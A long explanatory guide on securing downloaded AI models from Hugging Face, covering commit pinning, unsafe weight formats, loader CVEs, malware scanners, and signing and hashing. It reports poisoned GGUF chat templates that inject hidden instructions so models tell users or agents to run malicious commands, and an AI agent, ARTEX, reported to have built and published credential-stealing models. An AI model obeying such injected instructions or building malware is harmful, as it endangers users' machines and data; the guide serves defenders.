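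Pinning a commit hash also prevents a fault that can occur when a program checks a model before loading it. Checkmarx's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* describes a download function that makes one request for the file it checks and another for the whole repository. If the publisher adds a commit between the two requests, the program checks one version and loads a newer one without warning. When both requests specify the same commit, they return the same version. Checkmarx rates the fault's severity as low.

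### What happens to a pinned request later

If example-lab adds commits to `main`, the pinned request still fetches the March files. If it renames the repository, the hub redirects to the same history, which should still contain the March commit.

If a stranger takes over the name, the request fails on any machine without a cached copy. This causes an outage, but the team learns about the change before running the stranger's files.

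The request also fails on a new machine if example-lab deletes the repository. An owner can remove a single commit from a branch by rewriting the branch's Git history, and the hub may then keep serving that commit for a while or remove it. The team can't control which, so it should plan for the commit to disappear. In each of these cases, a request with a full commit hash returns either the March version or an error, as long as the software applies the pin to every file.

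### Files that escape the pin

When `auto_map` points to code in another repository, that code needs its own pin. The commit hash for the weights can't fix the code's version because the two repositories have separate histories. Transformers has a separate setting for this, `code_revision`. A team that pins only the weights may run new Python code every time the owner of the other repository updates it.

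Software can also accept a pin and then ignore it for some files, as vLLM did before version 0.22.0. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), a server that specified a revision could still load custom code, image processors and some weights from the default version. Operators could believe they were running a model they had reviewed when part of it came from a different version. Positive Technologies' *CVE-2026-47155* traces the fault to loading functions that did not pass the revision on. One omitted it when fetching code from another repository, and another when downloading a model stored as a single file in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models.

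Mondoo's *CVE 2026 47155* gives the flaw a severity score of 6.5 out of 10 and rates an attack as complex. An attacker would have to change a repository that the server already used. An accidental mixture of versions seems more likely, and it would be hard to diagnose because the operator would have started by ruling out a change of model.

The team can test for this kind of fault by starting the program from an empty cache and checking that the folder for `heron-8b` contains only one snapshot, named with the pinned hash. A second snapshot means that some part of the program requested a different version.

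*ASCENT* (2026), a research paper on language models that process long texts, provides a more complete record. It lists the Hugging Face commit for each model in its experiments. For many of the models, the configuration files also record the size and SHA-256 digest of every weight file, and the experiments stop if a file on disk doesn't match. The printed list shortens each commit hash to twelve characters, which is enough to recognise a commit but not to request it from the hub.

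### The price of standing still

A pinned model doesn't change when its publisher repairs it. If example-lab corrects a fault in the tokenizer in July, the insurance company will keep using the faulty one until someone updates the pin. Developers may be slow to do this. Of the model changes that Banyongrakkul and colleagues recorded, only 3% were replacements and 8% were removals, which suggests that developers seldom revisit a model once it works.

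Someone therefore has to watch for updates, and a model's page on the hub may not show all of them. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared 325 families of models on Hugging Face with the GitHub repositories that held their training code. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face, and some never did. In July and August 2020, for example, the developers of the Indonesian model `cahya/bert-base-indonesian-522M` made many changes on GitHub but none on Hugging Face. When they resumed work on the hub in late September, they carried over only a few changes, mainly to configuration files and converted weights. The study matched activity on the two sites by timing and did not trace individual fixes, so the average is approximate.

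Baseten, a company that runs models for customers, recommends reviewing the publisher's changes before moving a pin. This works well for code and configuration, because Git can display the altered lines. For weights, Git can show only that the file has a new digest and perhaps a new size. This doesn't show whether the model has become better at drafting letters or more likely to reveal personal data, so the team has to test it again. The March tests took three weeks.

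The work of testing each update is the strongest practical objection to pinning. A busy team may postpone every update, or move the pin without running the tests, which leaves it little better off than if it tracked `main`. A regular review, perhaps once a quarter, keeps the work predictable. Security fixes can't wait that long, so the team also needs a shorter set of tests that it can run within a day or two.

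A pin can also preserve a version that was bad from the start. If the March files contained malicious code, or if a stranger already held the name in March, every new server will download the same bad files. A later warning may not help, because Nguyen and colleagues note that warnings about flagged models don't carry through to the code that loads them. Someone has to compare new warnings with the inventory, which is another reason to record versions in it as well as names.

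### Keeping a private copy

Pinning fixes which version the team requests, but the publisher and the hub still decide whether that version remains available. A private mirror, a copy the company controls, removes this dependence. Baseten suggests either a private repository on Hugging Face or a general file store such as Amazon S3. A private repository on the hub protects against the publisher's decisions, but it will be unreachable during a Hugging Face outage.

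A mirror takes up storage. *ASCENT* lists the weights of one model with about seven billion parameters at 15.2 gigabytes, so a company that keeps several versions of several models will soon need a few hundred gigabytes. An insurer can afford that, though perhaps a student can't. The company also has to check that the model's licence allows copying and decide who may change the copy.

Without a pin, a mirror can have the same weakness as the public hub. A colleague might replace the files with a newer version under the same name, or an automatic job might copy the publisher's `main` branch every night. The table compares the three arrangements on a new machine with an empty cache.

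| Event | Pinned request to the public hub | Private mirror without a pin | Private mirror with a pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher adds a commit | Same files | Same files until somebody updates the mirror | Same files |
| The publisher deletes the model | Error | Same files | Same files |
| A stranger takes over the name | Error | Same files, unless the mirror copies the stranger's | Same files |
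| A colleague changes the mirror's current version | Same files | New files, without a warning | Same files, if the mirror keeps old versions |
| The publisher fixes a fault | No fix until the team moves the pin | No fix until somebody updates the mirror | No fix until somebody updates the mirror and moves the pin |

The combination is worth the extra work for a production system. A pin alone is enough for an experiment that the team could repeat with another model if the original disappeared.

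A mirror made on Hugging Face gets a new commit hash, so the team needs to pin the new hash and record the publisher's next to it. The team also has to copy the March version rather than `main`, which may have changed since. A plain file store has no commits, but the team can give each version its own folder, named with the publisher's hash, and prevent anyone from overwriting it.

Copied files can still refer to the public hub. An adapter's configuration still names the original base model, and an `auto_map` entry still points to the original code. The team has to copy those repositories too and change the references. The team can then block the production servers from reaching the public hub, so that any reference it overlooked causes an error during testing.

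### Automatic checks for unpinned downloads

After a team has pinned every model, a new colleague can still add an unpinned one by copying an example from a tutorial. Bandit, an open-source scanner that looks for security problems in Python code, can detect this with its rule *B615*. The rule flags Hugging Face model and dataset downloads that specify no revision, a branch such as `main`, or a tag such as `v1.0.0`, and recommends a specific commit instead. The team can run this check on every proposed code change and reject changes that fail.

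The rule suits the way most developers work, since most projects in Yasmin and colleagues' sample named their models only in source code. But Bandit reads Python code without running it, so it can't inspect an adapter's configuration on the hub or a command in a container's build file. It may also fail to determine a revision that the program reads from a settings file at run time. The test with an empty cache is more dependable in these cases, and the team can repeat it before each release.

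Bandit and similar scanners cannot check whether a commit is the one the team approved. A full hash copied from the model's page in June satisfies the rule, just as the approved March hash does. A short script can catch this mistake by comparing every hash in the code with the one in the team's approval report.

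## Inspecting weight files before loading them

A pin ensures that every server loads the version the insurance team chose, but that version could contain malicious code. With some file formats, opening the weights is enough to run it. If the production server instead loads `example-lab/heron-8b` without a pin, anyone who can change the repository may be able to run a program on that server the next time it loads the model. The program would have the same access as the loading software, which might include customers' letters and passwords for other systems.

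### Instructions and numbers

Many older weight files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, such as "create an empty dictionary, add this name, import that class, call it with these values", which the loader carries out in order. Pickle needs to import and call functions because Python programmers can define any kind of object, and each kind is rebuilt differently. But the ordinary loader doesn't restrict which functions a file can name. An attacker can name one that starts another program, and the loader will call it before the user sees any weights.

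PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, saves models with pickle, usually in files ending in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth`. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) describes PyTorch's main protection, `weights_only=True`, which restricts loading to tensors (arrays of numbers) and simple values such as text. This setting has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. Older versions by default, and any version when the setting is `False`, follow whatever instructions the file contains.

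Safetensors is a newer format that contains no executable instructions. A file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape and position, and the rest is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects any file in which the listed tensors don't exactly fill the space after the header. Nobody can therefore append a hidden program after the weights.

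GGUF, the single-file format common for compressed models, falls in between. Its weights are plain numbers, but the file also holds the model's settings and usually its chat template. The template is written in Jinja, a language for assembling text, and the software running the model applies it before every reply. According to Düzgün, runtimes written in C++, such as llama.cpp, use a restricted Jinja engine without Python, so the usual tricks for reaching the operating system from a template fail there. A malicious template can still add instructions to the conversation that the user never sees. GGUF loaders also ignore any data after the last tensor, so a file can contain an unrelated program.

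| Format | What the file contains | What happens on loading |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, ordinary loader | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | The loader runs any function the file names |
| Pickle, `weights_only=True` | The same | The loader builds arrays and simple values and rejects the rest |
| Safetensors | Numbers and a header describing them | The loader copies the numbers into memory |
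| GGUF | Numbers, settings and usually a chat template | The loader copies the numbers, and the runtime later applies the template |

None of these formats prevents a change in the model's behaviour. If example-lab retrains `heron-8b` in May, the new safetensors file is as safe to open as the old one, but the model may reveal personal data that it withheld in March. An attacker can also make the model give customers bad advice by changing only its weights. Safetensors protects the computer that loads the model, but the team still needs its tests to learn how the model behaves.

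### Flaws in loaders advertised as safe

A model stored as data is only as safe as the software that loads it. Digregorio and colleagues examined how five machine-learning libraries save and load models. They then searched for flaws in Keras, a deep-learning library, and Skops, which saves models from the scikit-learn library. The developers of both tools promoted them as a safer way to load complete models. Both tools describe a model's structure in JSON, a text format for data.

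The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which allowed a crafted model file to run code during loading. In most cases, the loaders turned names in the JSON into Python functions and called them, which recreated the problem with pickle even though the JSON contained no program. During the disclosure, Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." The maintainers fixed all six flaws.

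That is a fair description of Keras and pickle, but it is too broad for safetensors, whose loader builds only arrays. The more kinds of objects a format can describe, the riskier it is. ONNX limits a model to a fixed set of mathematical operations by default, which makes it safer but unsuitable for some models.

Digregorio and colleagues also asked 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models how comfortable they would be running certain lines of code, on a scale from 1 to 10. For Keras, the average rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when the code included `safe_mode=True`, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch's `weights_only=True`, the average rose only from 5.9 to 7.0. The researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the figures may not hold for developers in general. Still, the name "safe mode" seems to have reassured people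 more than it should have, given that until the fix, Keras silently ignored the setting when loading files in its older format.

### Python code in the repository

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code that computes with them. Transformers includes code for common architectures, but a publisher with a new design may have to supply Python files in the repository. Transformers is meant to run these files only if the caller sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Once run, they have the full permissions of the program that loads the model, whatever format the weights are in.

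*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* collected about 46,000 repositories with such code from five hubs. These repositories made up 3.20% of models on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, both larger shares than on Hugging Face. The researchers traced which of the 128,487 Python files could run while a model loads, kept 67,009, and searched these with four automated tools.

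Bandit reported problems in 7.70% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there were uses of `assert`, a Python statement for checking assumptions that is seldom a security problem. YARA, a tool that searches for known malware patterns, matched something in 6.98% of the repositories, mostly because files resembled a format for 3D drawings. The study found no clear evidence of embedded malware in these matches. It does not give a rate of malicious repositories, and neither percentage measures that rate.

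Two less frequent findings are more useful to someone reviewing a repository by hand. On Hugging Face, Bandit found 3,803 places where a repository's own code downloads something else from the hub without specifying a fixed commit. Semgrep, another code scanner, reported 1,557 uses of pickle through PyTorch. Even if the insurance team chooses a safetensors file and pins the repository's code, that code could still download a model that changes every week or open a pickle file.

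The same study analysed 612 developer discussions about these permission settings and found that people often confused them with pinning. Some thought that specifying a revision also gave permission to run the code, or that giving permission also pinned the revision. `revision` determines which version of the code the library fetches, and `trust_remote_code` determines whether the library runs it. A developer who sets only `trust_remote_code=True` agrees to run whatever the repository contains at each download, including code added after the developer chose that setting.

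### The loading flaw of June 2026

For about six months, setting `trust_remote_code=False` in Transformers did not reliably stop a malicious model from running code. Pluto Security disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports that an attacker only had to alter the model's configuration file, and the code ran during an ordinary call to `from_pretrained()`. Organisations used the setting to examine unfamiliar models safely, so a team following the recommended procedure could have infected its test machine.

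The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x (Tarre, 2026, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*). According to a post on longform.social, version 4.56.0 was released in August 2025 and the fixed version, 5.3.0, on 3 March 2026. Hugging Face released the fix without announcing the flaw, so for three months users had no particular reason to upgrade quickly. When the flaw became public, vulnerable versions still made up about a quarter of weekly installations, or seven to eight million downloads. Many of those probably came from automated systems, which often reinstall the same software for every test run.

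Other loading code had similar problems. *CVE-2026-5241*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, an image-matching model. When a user refused remote code, a setting in the repository's own configuration overrode that refusal. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that also bypassed the restriction on custom code.

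A milder fault affected Transformers 4.49.0 through 5.8.1. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) explains that the library saved one kind of repository code in its cache before checking whether the user had agreed to run it. The library still blocked the code from running. So if the insurance team finds unfamiliar Python files in that cache, it can't conclude from their presence that anyone ran them.

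The refusal setting is still worth using, as long as the team keeps the library up to date. Pinning the model to a commit would also have helped against CVE-2026-4372 if the approved configuration was clean, because a malicious configuration added later would not have reached the server. But teams often pin their software libraries too, and an old pin on Transformers would have kept the vulnerable version installed.

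### What scanners catch

Hugging Face scans every upload with a general antivirus program, a pickle scanner and two commercial model scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog. It then labels the file with the most severe result. Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* with documented automatic scanning as of October 2025.

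Digregorio and colleagues tested these scanners, with Hugging Face's permission, by uploading an example of each of their six attacks several weeks after the flaws had become public. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and the scan of the sixth never finished. It also labelled two harmless files "Unsafe". A "Safe" label means only that no scanner reported a problem, so a file with that label may still be malicious.

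False alarms help explain why published counts of dangerous models differ so much. Digregorio and colleagues cite an April 2025 figure from Protect AI, whose scan of 1.41 million repositories flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious. A scanner that reads a file without running it can only show that the file could do harm, so some of these models are probably harmless.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, instead ran the models. Their system, ModelShield, identifies a model's format, creates a suitable dummy input such as a random image, and then loads and runs the model in a separate process. It records the process's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file, connect to another computer or start a program. Loading a model normally causes thousands of these requests, most of them from the library, so ModelShield links each request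 to the loading or running step that caused it, then compares the sequences with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. The linking matters because 84% of the models flagged by an earlier method, which monitored requests without this context, were harmless.

The researchers ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, of which 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Four scanners that read files without running them detected 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41. These percentages cover only the malicious models ModelShield found, so they don't measure how many it missed. On a separate test set, ModelShield produced no false alarms but missed malicious code that never ran or did nothing harmful during the test. Ali and Case therefore recommend using scanners that run files together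 with scanners that only read them.

Half of the models took 12.3 seconds or less to analyse, and 90% took 35.5 seconds or less. That is slow for a hub with millions of repositories, though the researchers consider it practical. For a company that adopts a few models a year, the delay is trivial.

One of the 41 shows that a file's size alone can reveal a problem. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository that was presented as a Qwen2 language model but held only a malicious pickle file, which gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and every scanner on the hub had either reported no issue or not finished. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, while even a small language model's weights take up hundreds of megabytes.

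### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, a security researcher who publishes as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day.

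An account called `Mir2k` published two of them, which together had 1,946 of the downloads. The account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models people expected other developers to release. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, dates the two uploads to 22 and 24 November. Each file already contained a hidden Windows program for stealing passwords and controlling the computer remotely, but the chat templates were clean and nothing started the program.

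On 26 November, `Mir2k` replaced both templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied that command into Windows PowerShell would have started the hidden program, but loading the model or chatting with it did no harm by itself. What a user received under the same name therefore depended on the download date. A file downloaded on 25 November contained the malicious program without the instruction that led people to run it, and by 27 November the download contained both.

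A reviewer who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, so the insurance team needs to repeat its inspection whenever it moves a pin. Pinning the first upload would have kept the clean template, but also the hidden program. Because a GGUF file holds both the template and the weights, replacing the template changes the digest of the entire file, and the team can't tell from the new digest alone whether the weights changed too.

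The other account, `timdedid`, published three identical models aimed at AI agents, programs that let a model carry out tasks on a computer. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. This could work only if the user had allowed the agent to run commands.

Cornelißen (2026) found in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. But one of the `timdedid` files was still available from Ollama, another service for distributing models, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified the file without downloading it, because Ollama listed the same SHA-256 digest that Düzgün had published. A team that records the digests of its files can check them against such a warning in the same way, even if the names differ.

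The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody has established how many users ran the command. The scan also does not show that only five models in three million are malicious, because it was mainly a search for poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files. Ali and Case looked for harmful behaviour during loading and use, and found 41 malicious models among far fewer repositories.

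### An AI agent that published malicious models

Two days before the Malspark scan, JFrog found a new Hugging Face account distributing a fake version of a Llama language model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts JFrog's investigation. The model's configuration directed Transformers to Python files in the repository. These files collected passwords and access keys from the machine and sent them to another Hugging Face repository. A user who had set `trust_remote_code=True` would have run this code before the library read any weights. The fake model's repository also contained malicious pickle files, which PyTorch 2.6 or later would have blocked by default.

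Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the computer that had created it and published that computer's secrets. From those secrets, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent. About five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second malicious model, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

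JFrog sells a model scanner and benefits from publicity about such attacks, but the leaked data is unusually direct evidence of how the attacker worked. The techniques were not new, but an agent can produce another repository within hours, so blocking known account names will do little to stop this kind of attack.

### What to do before the first load

The insurance team should choose the file format first, because a good choice removes a whole class of attack. If `example-lab/heron-8b` offers both safetensors and pickle files, the team should copy only the safetensors files to its mirror, so that no program can fall back on pickle. If only pickle is available, the team can ask the publisher for another format, convert the file on an isolated machine, or load it with an up-to-date PyTorch and `weights_only=True`. If the file is GGUF, someone should read its template. Düzgün's free tool `gguf-radar`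 can find suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. ThreatRoundup also suggests giving llama.cpp a separate, reviewed template in place of the embedded one.

Next, the team should refuse the repository's Python code. Many models work without it, particularly once Transformers has added support for their architecture. If `heron-8b` can't run without its own code, a programmer should read every file that loading can reach, check for further downloads and uses of pickle, and pin the reviewed commit. Reading a few hundred lines of Python might take an afternoon, and the team has to repeat the review only when it changes the pin.

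Scanning comes third because it is the least certain of these measures. It takes little effort, and a warning is a good reason to stop and investigate. If the team would otherwise reject a pickle file or unread code, it should still do so after a clean scan.

The team should then load the model for the first time on a machine or in a container with no customer data, passwords or network connection, using files already copied there. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* found no hub that fully isolates a repository's code when it runs, so the team has to arrange this itself. If the machine must download from Hugging Face, the team should block it from uploading, since the code in JFrog's case sent stolen data to the hub itself. Loading a safetensors file normally involves a lot of reading from disk, but if the process tries to contact an unknown server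 or starts an unrecognised program, the team should keep the model off the production server until it knows why.

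## Verifying files with hashes and signatures

Even if the insurance team inspects `example-lab/heron-8b` and finds safetensors weights, ordinary settings and a harmless chat template, the files could still come from someone other than example-lab. If an intruder replaced the weights with a retrained set, a malware scanner would find nothing wrong, because the new file would also contain only numbers. To notice the replacement, the team has to compare the files with something the intruder couldn't change, such as a digest the team recorded in March or a signature that only example-lab could have made.

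The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for such signatures in June 2025. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it as suitable for models of any format and size. Their employers, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, all helped develop it.

### From a folder of files to a signature

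Example-lab first makes a manifest, which lists every file in the model's folder with its digest. For `heron-8b` it might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

```text
chat_template.jinja        5e0c19...
config.json                b27f44...
model-00001.safetensors    91d3a8...
model-00002.safetensors    0c6be2...
tokenizer.json             f48a07...
```

If somebody edits the template, only the first digest changes, so a failed check also tells the team which file to look at.

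The signing software then hashes the manifest itself. This gives one short digest for the whole model, because changing any file changes its line in the manifest and therefore the manifest's digest.

To sign the manifest, example-lab needs a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The software uses the private key to compute a signature from the manifest. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key should be able to make one. Once the file digests exist, signing a huge model takes hardly longer than signing a small one, since the signature covers only the manifest.

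Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that an envelope format holds the manifest and the signature together in a single file. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes an outer layer that adds what the recipient needs for the check, such as a public key or a chain of certificates. The signature file is separate from the model, so example-lab can upload it next to the weights without repackaging anything.

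When the team downloads the model in June, its verification software does the following:

1. It computes the digest of every file on the disk.
2. It compares these digests with the ones in the manifest.
3. It checks the signature on the manifest with the public key.
4. It checks that the key belongs to the signer the team expects.

If the software didn't check the manifest's signature, an intruder could replace the weights and write a new manifest to match. It also has to compare the weights with the hashes in the manifest, because an intruder could alter the weights and leave the genuine manifest in place.

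### Signing with a key or with an identity

A publisher can use the same signing key for years, either by itself or with a certificate that links the key to the company. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a version of the OpenSSF project's software, also covers keys stored on special hardware, which makes them harder to copy. The publisher has to protect a long-lived key for as long as it is in use, because anyone who steals it can sign anything in the publisher's name. Users also need a reliable way to get the public key.

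Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to an online identity. Its developers call this keyless signing, although it uses a key for a few minutes. An employee of example-lab signs in through an identity provider, much as people sign in to websites with a Google account. A Sigstore service called Fulcio then issues a short-lived certificate that connects the employee's identity to a new public key. The software signs the manifest with the matching private key and then discards that key.

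A second service, Rekor, records the signature in a public transparency log designed to make it hard for the operator to alter or remove an entry without detection. The entry also gives the time of signing, which the verifier needs because the certificate has since expired.

Even with the log, an attacker who got into example-lab's account could sign a fake `heron-9b`, and the signature would verify. But signing would also leave a public entry in the log under example-lab's identity. Example-lab would find out if it watched the log for entries it hadn't made. Otherwise, it might not find out until a customer complained.

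Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that verifying a keyless signature requires a connection to Sigstore's public services. Companies whose servers have no internet access can use keys or certificates instead. If the insurance team blocks its production servers from the internet, it can also verify example-lab's signature on the machine that fills its private mirror.

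### Deciding in advance whose signature counts

An attacker who replaces `heron-8b` can sign the replacement with their own key and put the matching public key in the signature file. The signature will be valid, so software that accepts any valid signature would accept the attacker's files.

This is why the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* includes the signer the user expects. For the team's model, with an invented address, it would look roughly like this:

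```shell
model_signing verify ./heron-8b \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "releases@example-lab.example" \
  --identity_provider "<provider example-lab uses>"
```

The command also specifies the provider that confirmed the identity, because a careless provider might let a stranger register the same address.

The team should get both values from example-lab's own website or staff and store them with the March approval, because values copied from the repository in June might be the attacker's. If a later release has a different signer, the team should ask example-lab about it before changing the command.

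| Successful check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A file's digest matches a recorded one | The file has the expected bytes | Who made the file |
| The manifest's digest matches a recorded one, and the files match the manifest | All listed files are the expected version | Files that aren't on the list |
| The expected signer's signature is valid, and the files match the manifest | That signer vouched for these files | Whether this is the version the team tested |
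| The signature is in the transparency log | Somebody signed under that identity at a known time | Whether that person was entitled to use the identity |

None of these checks tests the model's behaviour. If `heron-8b` reveals personal data or contains a backdoor from its training, example-lab can still sign it, and every check will succeed.

### How verification succeeds on the wrong files

The most common gap is probably a signature that covers too few files. A publisher may sign the weights, which seem the valuable part, and leave out the chat template and configuration. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) examined this gap using fifteen language and vision-language models, altering only the surrounding templates, scripts and settings. When the signature did not cover these files, the changes still affected the final output in most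 cases, though somewhat less often than without any defence. The changes were harmless, such as an added notice.

Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the complete bundle blocks this kind of tampering. This is true, but only if the verifier requires the original publisher's signature, because anyone who alters a template and uploads the bundle under a new name can sign every file in it with their own key.

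An OMS manifest can cover the whole folder, so example-lab has little reason to leave any file out. The team should still compare the manifest with the files its program loads, and reject a folder that contains unlisted files, since one of them could be a dangerous Python file. Files from other repositories, such as an adapter's base model, need their own manifest.

A digest also gives little protection against an intruder if the expected value comes from the same place as the file. Someone who can replace the weights on a web page can usually edit the digest printed beside them. Comparing the two will then detect a damaged download but not the replacement. Gan and Ghodsi note that model descriptions on Hugging Face can include checksums from the provider, but readers can't confirm them with certainty. A script that fetches the expected digest from the hub at every installation has the same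 weakness. Using the digest in the team's approval report avoids it, provided that the people who can change the mirror can't also change the report.

An old signature can still verify after the publisher has replaced the release. Suppose example-lab discovers in July that its February release reveals personal data, and publishes a corrected one. An intruder who controls the storage could put back the February files with their genuine signature, and they would pass verification. Kliukovkin describes this as a rollback or freeze attack and adds that the intruder could also substitute a different model by the same publisher. If the verifier accepts anything that example-lab has signed, a signed `heron-1b` will pass as `heron-8b`.

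Kliukovkin therefore proposes that the verifier require a particular model name and, where possible, a version, as well as a signer. In June 2025 the OMS developers were still working on ways to include details such as the model's version in the signature file. For the model it approved, the team can more simply accept only the March manifest's digest. It still wouldn't know from this check whether a newer release exists, a problem Kliukovkin lists as unsolved in the design.

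Finally, the files can change after the check but before a program loads them. Many companies run models on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. In the arrangement Kliukovkin studied, one program downloads the model into a folder, then a second program loads it and answers requests. If the first program also verifies the files, anything else with write access to that folder could alter them afterwards. And if only the second program restarts, it reloads the files without a new check, because the first program doesn't run again.

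Giving the second program read-only access reduces the danger, though an administrator or another program in the same group of containers might still be able to write to the folder. Gan and Ghodsi cite an insider attack at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, where an intern sabotaged internal models, as a reason to verify models regularly and ideally before every use.

### What hashing costs

Verification has to process every byte of the model, and the time this adds depends mostly on when it happens. Kliukovkin measured this on a rented Amazon server with 32 gigabytes of memory, using test files the size of models with roughly one, seven and 70 billion parameters. The smallest file downloaded in under four seconds, too quickly for a useful comparison. The table gives the median times for the other two.

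| Size of the files | Download only | Hashing during download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the processor could hash the data much faster than it arrived. A separate pass after the download added 7% for the 14-gigabyte model, which the server could keep in memory, and 53% for the 140-gigabyte model, which it had to read back from disk.

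For a model the size of `heron-8b`, the slower method would add perhaps 15 seconds, too little to justify skipping the check. For a service that starts extra copies of a very large model whenever traffic rises, it would add almost 20 minutes to each start.

Kliukovkin timed only the hashing, not the signature check, which may involve contacting Sigstore but shouldn't take longer for larger models. The server's disk was fairly slow, at 125 mebibytes per second. With much faster storage, hashing might no longer fit entirely within the download time.

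Gan and Ghodsi of Purdue University designed Sentry for systems where the processor's hashing speed matters. Some servers copy weights straight from storage into the memory of the GPU, the chip that runs the model, bypassing the main processor. Sentry hashes the weights on the GPU as they load.

An ordinary hash function works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. But a GPU is fast only when it can perform thousands of operations at once. One of Sentry's methods therefore uses a Merkle tree. It divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes the blocks in parallel, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains.

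The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters. Hashing it on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. Sentry was up to 269 times faster with SHA-3, a newer function. On the same GPU, it was at most 30 times faster with SHA-256, because modern CPUs have built-in instructions for that function. The version of Sentry that used the least memory needed only 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for a model of about 8.6 gigabytes.

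These results are consistent with the KServe measurements. Hashing on the processor adds almost no time during a slow download, but it adds to the loading time when a server reads a stored model from a fast disk, because there is no such wait. Sentry also leaves less time for someone to change the weights after the check.

Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the tests didn't include models as large as those many companies now use. Its tree-based digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the publisher has to sign a digest that Sentry can reproduce. Sentry's model check covers only the weights, so the template, tokenizer and configuration need a separate check.

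### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a large publisher that signs its models. After the release of the OMS specification, HiddenLayer reported that NVIDIA was signing all its own models in NGC, its catalogue of AI software, and that Google was working on a prototype. Other companies' models in NGC may not be signed.

On Hugging Face, a publisher can add the signature file to the repository. But the signature protects users only if someone checks it, and Kliukovkin found that checking at download was still a manual task. The public code that Nguyen and colleagues examined suggests the same.

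Red Hat distributes a tool that automates the check. An administrator labels the deployments to verify, and the tool adds a step that checks the model's OMS signature before the server starts. Kliukovkin notes that the tool examines files already on the disk and can't require a particular digest. It also depends on the administrator to label every deployment that needs verification.

Kliukovkin's study proposes building verification into KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes. Kubernetes clusters can already block containers without an approved signature from starting, but that check happens before KServe downloads the model, so it can't cover the model's files. The proposal adds a second check to the component that downloads them.

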